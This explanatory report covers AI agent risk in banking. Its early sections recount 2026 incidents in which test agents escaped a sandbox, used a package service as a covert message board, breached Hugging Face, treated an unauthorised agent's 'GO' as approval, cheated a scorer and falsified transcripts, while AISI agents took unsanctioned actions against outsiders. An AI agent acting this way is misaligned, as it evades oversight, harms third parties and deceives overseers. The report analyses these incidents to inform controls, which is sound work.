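Kwon apologised at the hearing and said that OpenAI would in future notify affected organisations even when it had only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing its agents' test activity back to November 2025. It had also begun to monitor models during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. This monitoring let it warn New South Wales within 48 hours of another hack the week before the hearing, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The monitoring did not prevent that hack, but it shortened the delay in notification, which had previously been months.

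The files themselves were probably worth little to anyone, but searching for similar cases is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Although those figures cover all its incidents, not just the Medicare one, they suggest that an organisation estimating the average cost of an unsafe action should include the cost of finding out what else the agent did.

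The Australian government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. The taskforce will consider whether anyone committed a crime. Ministers are considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The breach of Hugging Face

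Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded.

OpenAI had placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. But the agents could install software from an internal package service that could reach the internet. OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used previously unknown weaknesses in the package service to get online, and how they used the service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work.

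From there, agents used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and other weaknesses, to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although agents based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the message board had roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

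Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It cut off their access on 13 July, and the daily totals in its report add up to 17,613 recorded actions, according to the commentator Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July. By then its agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the link a day later.

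OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July, agents overloaded the package service, and it failed. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know what the other team's observations meant. Agents were back online by 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals.

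METR found that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. In one case from OpenAI's account, an agent noted in its written reasoning that its task covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give approval, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Some agents in the same set-up refused to take part.

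The tests also gave agents a reason to keep looking for workarounds. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, the main motive for attacking Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, so the attack did not raise their scores.

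A bank can also set an impossible task by accident, such as by telling an agent to reconcile two ledgers when one of the records no longer exists. The bank would need the agent to stop and report the problem. OpenAI says it is now training its models to do that and to distrust instructions from agents that aren't authorized to give them.

METR's investigation is the best outside evidence on the incident, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, apart from what they flag in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report.

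They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, usually to hide cheating from an imagined scorer. An organisation that wants to reconstruct what an agent did therefore needs logs that the agent can't alter.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products, but it gave no total cost. It took the research model out of use and delayed the training of new ones. It is also rebuilding its sandboxes so that the failure of one shared service no longer opens a path to the internet. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

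OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI produced both estimates after the event, and behaviour is easier to catch when you already know to look for it. If the estimates are even roughly right, safety depends heavily on the set-up around a model, and an organisation that builds its own agent on a bare model can't assume that it gets the same protection.

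### What narrower permissions would have changed

Removing one permission or adding one approval step would probably have prevented the incident at Amazon. Services Australia could only have fixed the website, because the agent had no account there to restrict.

The test required the agent to look things up on the web, so cutting off its internet access would have made the task pointless. OpenAI could have limited it to a list of approved sites, but that list might well have included the Medicare portal, which was a sensible place to look for health spending figures. OpenAI therefore depended partly on the agent stopping when a site refused it access, and partly on someone watching its traffic in case it didn't.

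The ExploitGym tasks didn't need the open internet, so isolation should have worked better there. OpenAI had set up isolation, but the package service connected every sandbox to the others and to the outside world. Tighter permissions on that service would have helped, but they would not have been enough on their own, because the agents exploited flaws in the software that was supposed to enforce the permissions. A second barrier behind the first would have given OpenAI more time, and so would acting on the warnings from May.

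An organisation can work out the harm an agent could do within its access by reading the list of the agent's permissions and assuming it uses all of them at the worst moment. A water company might find that its maintenance agent can switch off a pump. The list doesn't show what the agent could do beyond its access. To assess that, the company would have to know which other systems the agent's computer can reach, what happens if one of the barriers fails, and how the agent behaves when it can't finish a job.

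### Why a test rate is not a bank's probability of harm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives enough detail to break the result down by model.

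| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people's vigilance. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down the runs within an hour.

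AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do at their most capable, so the agents had not broken out of anything. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. It has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

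Using the 8% as the share of unsafe actions in the expected-loss formula would be a mistake. In the refund example, it would raise the estimate from 10 unsafe refunds a day to 82, for reasons unrelated to refunds. AISI's agents were told to break into a simulated network, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed. A bank's refund agent has a different job and normally has its safeguards on.

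The units don't match either, because AISI counted runs, each made up of many steps, while the formula needs a share of individual actions. The average also depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the same behaviour would have given a rate of 21%.

The runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The ten affected runs therefore provide less information than ten unrelated failures would. The 44 clean runs are weak evidence too. Even if they had been independent, a true rate of 6% would produce 44 clean runs about one time in 15.

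The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured can't be applied to AISI's 8%, because OpenAI was measuring attacks on infrastructure in a different test. More analysis may explain the behaviour better. AISI was still settling the scope of an outside review by METR when it published, and Anthropic said in September that it planned to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself.

The bank can't treat 8% as a cautious upper limit either. AISI looked for agents that went beyond the scope of a test and acted against outsiders. Its count would not have included an agent that used valid permissions to delete its operator's production system, as Kiro reportedly did.

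## Large US banks: limits on their own agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks set up internal teams to examine their own systems. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes the limits that followed. By then all the major US banks were running agents in wealth management, payments and other functions, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a longer version of the Reuters report.

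### What the agents do

BNY, a New York bank that holds or administers $59.4 trillion of assets for clients, has "digital employees", some of which have company logins. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* relays a June 2025 Wall Street Journal description of two types. One finds weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes code to fix them, and submits the code to a manager for approval. The other validates payment instructions. BNY gave neither type broad access to company-wide information.

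If staff release every payment instruction that the second agent has passed, its mistakes go out with the rest.

BNY's agents also handle client queries. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that hasn't settled. An agent can read the message and pull the records.

By April 2026 BNY had about 140 digital employees. PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) reports the bank's claims that AI helps it take on new clients more than 20% faster and resolve compliance matters more than 30% faster, and that AI writes about 40% of its code. These figures cover AI-assisted work in general, so they don't isolate what the agents contribute. The code figure doesn't measure productivity, because it leaves out the time people spend checking and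 repairing what the AI wrote. Ni's American Banker article *BNY* (2026) reports that in July the bank called the effect on its clients "measurable", which was also BNY's own judgement.

Goldman Sachs has been developing agents based on Anthropic's Claude model to account for trades and transactions and to vet and take on clients. Portfolio's *AI-ügynökökkel támad a Goldman Sachs* (February 2026), a Hungarian account of a CNBC interview, reports that the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, expected to introduce them soon. The agents could shorten both processes considerably, but the report gives no launch date or measured gain and doesn't specify which steps would need a person's approval. Thousands of people work in these areas, but Argenti thought it too early to expect job cuts, though the bank might gradually replace some outside suppliers. Goldman had also made Devin, an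 autonomous coding agent it began testing in 2025, widely available to its engineers.

Anthropic claims that the 10 largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). This measures sales more than the authority banks give AI agents, because a bank counts as a user whether its staff draft letters with Claude or its agents open accounts.

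More detailed figures come from an unnamed institution. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe how they automated know-your-customer checks for a US consumer credit product. In these checks, a lender confirms who an applicant is. One agent directs four others, which verify identity documents, fetch credit-bureau data, check the rules on bank transfers and work out whether the applicant needs extra verification. The system then passes or rejects the applicant, or refers the case to a person.

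Before the agents were introduced, staff and fixed software rules handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day and the rest within a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before. Roughly one in nine applicants could not use the system because it required two working means of contact, such as a phone number and an email address. If they are counted, about 71% of applicants got a same-day result. These figures come from the authors, and the lender's records are confidential.

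### The controls banks reported in November

Reuters based its account on unnamed banking and industry sources and didn't attribute any of the internal controls to a particular bank. It gave no figures for lost productivity, so the drawbacks in this table are inferences from how each control works.

| Control | Sources | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from critical systems | 4 | How far a fault or break-in can spread | Staff must carry out steps the agent can't reach |
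| Fewer logins, activities and systems | 2 | Damage an agent can do with valid access | More cases go to people |
| Passwords and activity records out of reach | 3 | Stolen logins and altered evidence | Engineers must rebuild connections to tools |
| Caps on running time | 1 | Long searches for a way around an obstacle | Long jobs may stop half-finished |
| Caps on volume | 1 | Total loss before someone notices | The bank loses the saving on work above the cap |
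| Separate test environments | 2 | Harm to real systems during tests | Tests are less like real work |
| Kill switches (under review) | 4 | How long an incident lasts | The agent's work stops too |
| Fallback processes (in testing) | 1 | Disruption after a shutdown | The bank must keep people and systems ready |

One source concluded from what happened in July that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Most of these controls therefore work outside the model. For example, a bank can store a password in a separate program that checks the agent's request and logs in on its behalf. The agent cannot copy the password or use it elsewhere, but it can still misuse the open connection.

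Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. This is difficult because the login is valid, so a bank would have to look for other signs, such as an employee's account opening hundreds of records a minute.

According to Hindustan Times, institutions need to record which systems an agent entered, what it did and whether a person approved it. The falsified transcripts that METR found show why agents shouldn't be able to edit those records, but the records must also be usable. The lender that Guda and colleagues describe had logs, but nobody could reliably trace them to a particular applicant's case. The team had to change every tool to carry the case number, then retest each one.

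Capping an agent's volume can reduce losses by a larger percentage than it reduces the work done. In the refund example, 1,000 cases a day produced an expected loss of $357,700 a year, partly because people could review only 600 of them. With a cap of 500, people could review every case, and the expected loss would fall by 85% to $54,750. But reviewing every case would also turn a net gain of about $270,000 a year over manual work into a net loss of about $18,000.

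A cap on running time gives a stuck agent less time to look for a workaround. A cap alone would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because those agents left messages that others could pick up. It can also cause problems by stopping a job partway through, such as when an agent has corrected only one of two ledgers. Banks need to design long jobs so that they can stop safely.

Separate test environments address the July incidents most directly, since those began in tests. But they can't reproduce everything an agent will encounter in a working bank. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told Reuters that deployed agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal. He sees banks putting more emphasis on monitoring agents in use.

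A kill switch would have to disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had started. Banks also need someone to do the agent's work while it is disconnected, so they are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. If an agent completed 1,000 loan files a day and the remaining staff could complete 200, three days without the agent would leave a backlog of 2,400 files.

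A bank saves little labour if it keeps enough people to take over all the agent's work, but if it lets them go, switching the agent off becomes so expensive that managers may hesitate to do it. In February, Goldman could have returned the work to people fairly cheaply because those who knew it were still there. Replacing outside suppliers would reduce that spare capacity.

One of Reuters' sources said banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. The comparison helps assign responsibility, but a software update can change an agent's behaviour overnight without changing its login. In Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and security, recommends reassessing controls whenever a company changes an agent's model, tools, prompt or mandate. He would scale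 the reassessment to the risk of the change. He also wants auditors to test whole sequences of actions, including unexpected paths, as well as individual steps.

The sources said that no bank had yet been affected by an incident like those in July, and that some of the access controls already existed. US banks had also begun restricting their internal agents before July, so part of the new work is testing and extending old controls. One source reported a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. This could reduce productivity more than any single control, but nobody has published an estimate.

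### What narrower access did to one lender

The lender in Guda and colleagues' paper limited the data its agent could see, which created extra work for people. Separate software extracted the required fields from applicants' documents and removed or disguised personal information, so the model never saw the raw documents. This reduced the risk of hidden instructions reaching the model and kept personal data away from an outside AI supplier. But the agent couldn't make decisions that depended on anything else in the documents. Those cases went to reviewers and made up part of the one in five that the system referred.

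The authors' formula for the average time per case shows why the referral rate matters:

E[L] = L_auto + (1 − p)·W

The average wait is the time the agents take plus the extra time for human review, averaged over all cases. If the agents finish 80% of cases and every review takes the full week allowed, review adds 1.4 days to the average. If tighter limits doubled the share of cases referred for review to 40%, review would add 2.8 days. The average applicant would then wait about as long as under the old process, which had a reported median of two to three days.

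Narrower access can also speed up the work. Outside suppliers limit how often a lender may call their systems, so the number of cases it can process is at most

T ≤ min(R_j / d_j)

where R_j is the number of calls that supplier j allows in a given period and d_j is the number each case uses. If a credit bureau accepts 1,000 calls an hour and each case needs two, the lender can process at most 500 cases an hour. An agent that makes five calls per case would reduce the limit to 200.

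Guda and colleagues are only partly right that least privilege raises the ceiling by restricting which tools an agent can call. Removing an unnecessary tool eliminates the calls to it, but an agent that may use the credit bureau can still call it five times when two would do. The lender would also need to cap calls per case.

A delay in human approval caused a mistake in another part of the system. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high enough credit scores, but until someone signed off the new policy, the agents kept applying the old rule and checking these applicants unnecessarily. Internal audit found the mistake, which the lender's monitoring had missed.

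The paper is inconsistent about when the sign-off step was introduced. One passage attributes the delay to that step, but another describes it as part of the remedy added afterwards. Either way, the paper sensibly proposes that the system send affected cases to people while a newer policy is waiting for approval.

### Service accounts with more access than the task needs

A service account is a login for software. The lender's identity system had no process for restricting a service account to one agent's task, so the agents initially used accounts with far more access than any single task required.

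In an access review, an organisation checks whether each person's role justifies their permissions. Reviewers at this lender found the excess permissions and could see that nobody had justified them, but they had no suitable role to reduce the access to. The existing roles described employees with job duties, and none described an agent with a short, narrow task.

At another bank, a periodic review that compares permissions with job titles might miss excess permissions. Suppose the bank gives an agent the role of "onboarding analyst" and the permissions that go with it. A human analyst may need credit reports on dozens of applicants in a day, but the agent needs only one applicant's report at a time, for a few seconds. The agent would still pass the review because its permissions match its role.

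Guda and colleagues say the audit finding didn't depend on anyone having abused the extra access. The lender had to show that an agent *could not* exceed its mandate, and a clean activity log can't show that. Their remedy is to check every tool call, which they call an event e, against the rule

cap(e) ∈ Allowed(role(e), wf(e))

The operation the agent requests must be on the list allowed for its role and current workflow. A control point checks the request and records it before the tool runs, then records the result. If the request fails the check, the case goes to a person.

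The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the lender can tell from a case number alone whether a case followed all five control rules. The rules cover least privilege, record-keeping, current policies, removal of personal data and the ability to reconstruct a decision. The main condition is that every tool call and every request to the model passes through the lender's control point. If a developer bypasses it by connecting an agent directly to another system, the records may still look complete. The paper describes this as the main way the guarantee would fail in practice.

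Even if the conditions hold, an agent can use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose, and a well-documented decision can still be wrong. The list of allowed operations also has to be right. The only public evidence from the project is a retrospective account by practitioners, so it can't show how often other lenders give agents too much access.

The industry association Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and the identity vendor Strata surveyed enterprises and also found that identity systems designed around people were poorly suited to agents.

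### How widely financial firms use agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) reports that 62% of financial organisations use AI agents, while 27% of respondents reported no agents and 11% didn't know. The survey counted simple task bots as agents, along with systems that choose their own actions, so the 62% doesn't measure the share of firms using agents as defined at the start of this reference.

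The 340 responses came from individuals around the world, and several could have worked for the same institution. About 126 respondents (37%) worked for banks or credit unions. Others worked for fintech companies, insurers, cloud providers or regulators. The Cloud Security Alliance recruited respondents through its own network, partner organisations and industry events, according to the accompanying press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026). Anjuna, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned the survey. The association advises reading the results as a guide to direction rather than as precise measurements.

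Of the organisations using agents, 63% used them for customer service, the most common use, 47% for cyber-security and IT, 44% for back-office work and 41% for fraud detection and money-laundering checks. Fewer used them for credit underwriting (22%) or trading and investment (20%), where a mistake can commit the firm's money.

Among respondents whose organisations used agents, 7% said people made all the decisions and 55% said agents performed tasks under active human oversight. Another 33% let agents act alone in low-risk situations, and 5% let them take critical actions independently. The report describes that last group as an early sign of risk to the financial system, but it includes only about ten respondents.

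One in five respondents knew of an AI-related security incident, another 21% were unsure, and nearly a third of all respondents skipped the question. These answers are consistent with what sources told Reuters, that no bank had suffered an incident like those in July. The survey covered AI-related incidents in general, which could include an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot. It also closed on 1 March, more than four months before the Hugging Face attack.

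Of the respondents, 33% ranked excessive permissions or weak authorisation for agents and tools among the three greatest AI security risks, and 61% included leaks of sensitive data. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) suggests that the concern about permissions is reasonable. It reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations surveyed. The survey covered organisations across industries, not just banks, and was commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for AI.

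## Banks and the agents their customers use

A bank can narrow its own agent's permissions, rewrite its instructions or switch it off, but it can't do any of this to an agent that a customer gets from another company. The customer instructs that agent and the other company designs it, so the bank decides only whether and how the agent may reach the account.

The question became pressing in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its users. Some people had given AI agents their banking usernames and passwords. In October, the positions of six large US financial firms became public.

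### Six different policies

National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes the policies of JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Charles Schwab and Wells Fargo. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) covers Bank of America, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* covers Morgan Stanley.

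| Firm | Position in October 2026 | What it still allowed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents in customer accounts, and no third-party logins with customers' passwords (13 October) | Reading data through providers such as Plaid |
| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to deposits until it has rules on who is liable (14 October) | Talks with agent companies about having a person approve money leaving an account |
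| Citi | No third-party agents logging in or making transactions on its digital platforms (16 October) | Limited reading of data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse (16 October) | Planned connections that can read data but can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block; new terms from 24 November put the risk on the customer | Agents at the customer's own risk, though the bank may block particular tools |
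| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents from its platforms (reported 22 October) | None reported |

On an earnings call, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, defended his bank's policy. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

There is little public evidence of rogue agents. Axios reported that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, but Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab was blocking roughly 10 to 20 attempts a week. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

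The word "unauthorised" causes some of the confusion, because a customer may have given an agent access to an account without the bank's permission. A banking source told Reuters that an agent's activity is not automatically unauthorised if the customer chose to share the login. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) relays an Axios reporter's later comment that many of the agents seemed to have valid logins, but that other activity suggested some had got in without permission.

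### Giving the agent a password

The simplest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the customer's username and password. The agent signs in on the bank's website, and if the bank texts a security code, the customer passes it on. The agent can then do anything the customer could do online.

When an agent uses a customer's login, the bank sees what looks like an ordinary login. According to National Law Review, the agent has the customer's full permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. As with an agent that uses an employee's login, the bank has to rely on indirect signs to detect it, and may lock out a real customer by mistake. The bank also can't restrict only the agent. If it lowers the account's daily transfer limit from $5,000 to $500, the new limit applies to the customer too.

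Withdrawing an agent's access usually means changing the customer's password. National Law Review advises banks to be ready to do this on request, to reset the list of trusted devices, and to have staff ask which agent the customer used and who provides it.

Wells Fargo already offers people a better arrangement than sharing a password. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version) lets an account owner appoint a delegate, such as a relative or bookkeeper, who logs in with a separate username and password. The owner chooses whether the delegate can only view the account or also make transactions, and the bank can remove the delegate without locking out the owner. An agent using the customer's password has no identity of its own, so the bank can't limit or remove its access separately from the customer's.

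### Read-only access

To give an agent read-only access, the customer signs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never receives the password. The customer then chooses which accounts to share, and the bank gives an approved data company, such as Plaid, a token for those accounts. The data company passes balances and transactions to the agent.

The bank can see which company is asking for data and can cancel its token without affecting the customer's login. Banks have been moving apps towards token-based connections for years. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* covers an earlier dispute over budgeting and fee-refund apps. It reports that these connections limit how much data an app can take and how often, while contracts limit what the app may do with the data afterwards.

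The agent can't make an unintended payment through this connection, but it can leak what it reads. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the outside company's privacy terms will apply to the shared information. The agent can also give bad advice, and a customer who follows it will usually bear the loss.

Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the protocol can carry instructions to move money as well as requests to read data, so any read-only limit would come from the permissions Schwab sets.

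AI companies have begun offering this kind of access themselves. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through a read-only feature in Google Wallet, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

The legal right to such data is uncertain. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with companies their customers had authorised. Bank trade groups sued, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. Open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The answer to the second could determine whether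 an agent's developer has any right to connect. For now, read-only access depends largely on what each bank allows.

### Payments that a person confirms

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants a person to approve money leaving an account. An agent could prepare a transfer and submit it through its own connection to the bank. The bank would show the customer the payee and amount in its app, and make that one transfer only after the customer confirmed it.

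This would give the bank separate records of the agent's request and the customer's approval. The bank could also limit the agent to certain payees or $500 a day, and could later withdraw the agent's right to propose payments but keep its read access. But in October none of the six firms announced such a service for outside agents, and JPMorgan gave no timeline for giving them direct access.

The agent must not be able to press the confirm button, because if it can operate the customer's phone, it may be able to approve its own request. The customer also has to notice mistakes. Someone who expects a water bill may approve $180 to "City Water" without realising that a planted instruction has changed the account number. A bank could show a warning whenever a payment is going to an account the customer has not paid before.

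Each confirmation takes some of the customer's time, but far less than finding a bill and typing in its details. An agent that handles 12 bills a month would need 12 short approvals.

### Who bears the loss

US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised payments if they report them in time. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, a law-firm article, puts the usual maximum at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers. Card networks often reduce the customer's share to zero, but neither protection applies if the payment counts as authorised.

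Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, generally treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, this holds even if that person exceeds the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The rule predates AI agents, and it is unclear how it applies when the customer gives a password to software run by a company. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial-services lawyers expect the use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

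Suppose a customer gives an agent a password and asks it to pay a $180 bill, but it pays $1,800. If courts treat the agent like a relative who borrowed the password, the customer bears the loss unless the payee returns the money. If a criminal instead steals the password from the agent's developer and takes $1,800, the argument for applying the legal limit on the customer's loss is much stronger, because the customer never gave the criminal access.

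The banks' new contracts make customers bear more of these losses. Wells Fargo's terms treat an agent's transactions as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeded its instructions, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report that draws on American Banker, Wired and TechCrunch. The May agreement already made customers responsible for a human delegate's unwanted transactions unless the law says otherwise. Citi's new terms, introduced in November, go further and hold customers responsible even if the agent is hacked or leaks their login details. Those terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools.

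JPMorgan's revised terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, treat customers who give an agent access to their accounts as having authorised everything it does. PNC's new agreement, effective in December, bans transactions by third-party agents unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. Ally and Citizens have warned customers that they may be responsible for what their agents do.

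Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such contracts and warnings don't automatically override federal consumer protections. The conflict is greatest over stolen passwords, because Citi's terms make customers liable for the losses and federal law may limit that liability.

Ending an agent's permission can also be difficult. Wells Fargo requires customers to withdraw it in time, keep proof that they did and show it if asked. They remain responsible until the bank has been told. The bank says this is because customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see them. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on. A customer who also changes the password and notifies the bank doesn't have to rely on the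 agent obeying.

Having customers confirm each transfer would leave less to argue about, but it could weaken their claims. Someone who approved $1,800 on the bank's screen would struggle to call the payment unauthorised. A customer who buys something through an agent may be able to dispute the purchase itself. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing a purchase. The bank can often recover a refund from the merchant if the merchant can't prove that the cardholder authorised the payment. Mondaq expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to block agents' purchases.

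At the November conference PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The company best able to change the agent's design would then pay, if it had the money. In the earlier dispute Bloomberg described, banks warned that a hacked start-up might not be able to compensate its users.

### Protecting customers or protecting deposits

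The security argument for blocking password access is strong even without evidence of widespread losses. An agent with full access can make mistakes, or an attacker can take control of it. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial-planning company Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer".

Banks profit when customers leave money in accounts that pay little interest. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while an agent might move spare cash into an account paying between 3.3% and 5%. At those rates, $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

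Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that agents could automatically move many households' deposits to where they earn more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. Slok argues that losing cheap deposits would also make it harder for banks to fund loans.

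The $47 billion is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because customers need some of that money for next week's bills and few people use agents yet. Still, it gives banks a reason to keep outside agents away from payments. Banks also want to keep their relationship with customers. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash-moving service, Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing an AI assistant called Charley.

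Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to The Paypers, though officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. The investor David Sacks calls read-only access a sensible interim step but wants banks to support agents that customers direct. He cites American Express, whose connection to Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access.

Banks can have both motives at once, and read-only access is consistent with either. How a bank treats payments that an agent proposes and the customer confirms would be better evidence of its motives. Confirmation would address much of the security problem, but a customer could still move $10,000 to a better account with one tap. If a bank lets its own assistant propose such transfers but refuses them from outside agents under the same controls, security alone will be a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

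## How bank supervisors in the United States and Singapore judge agent authority

A bank that lets an agent move money must be able to justify that decision to its supervisor, the public authority that checks whether banks are sound and obey the law. The federal bank supervisors in the United States are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Their examiners read a bank's records, question its staff and can issue "matters requiring attention", which are formal findings of problems the bank must fix.

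### Model risk guidance leaves agents out

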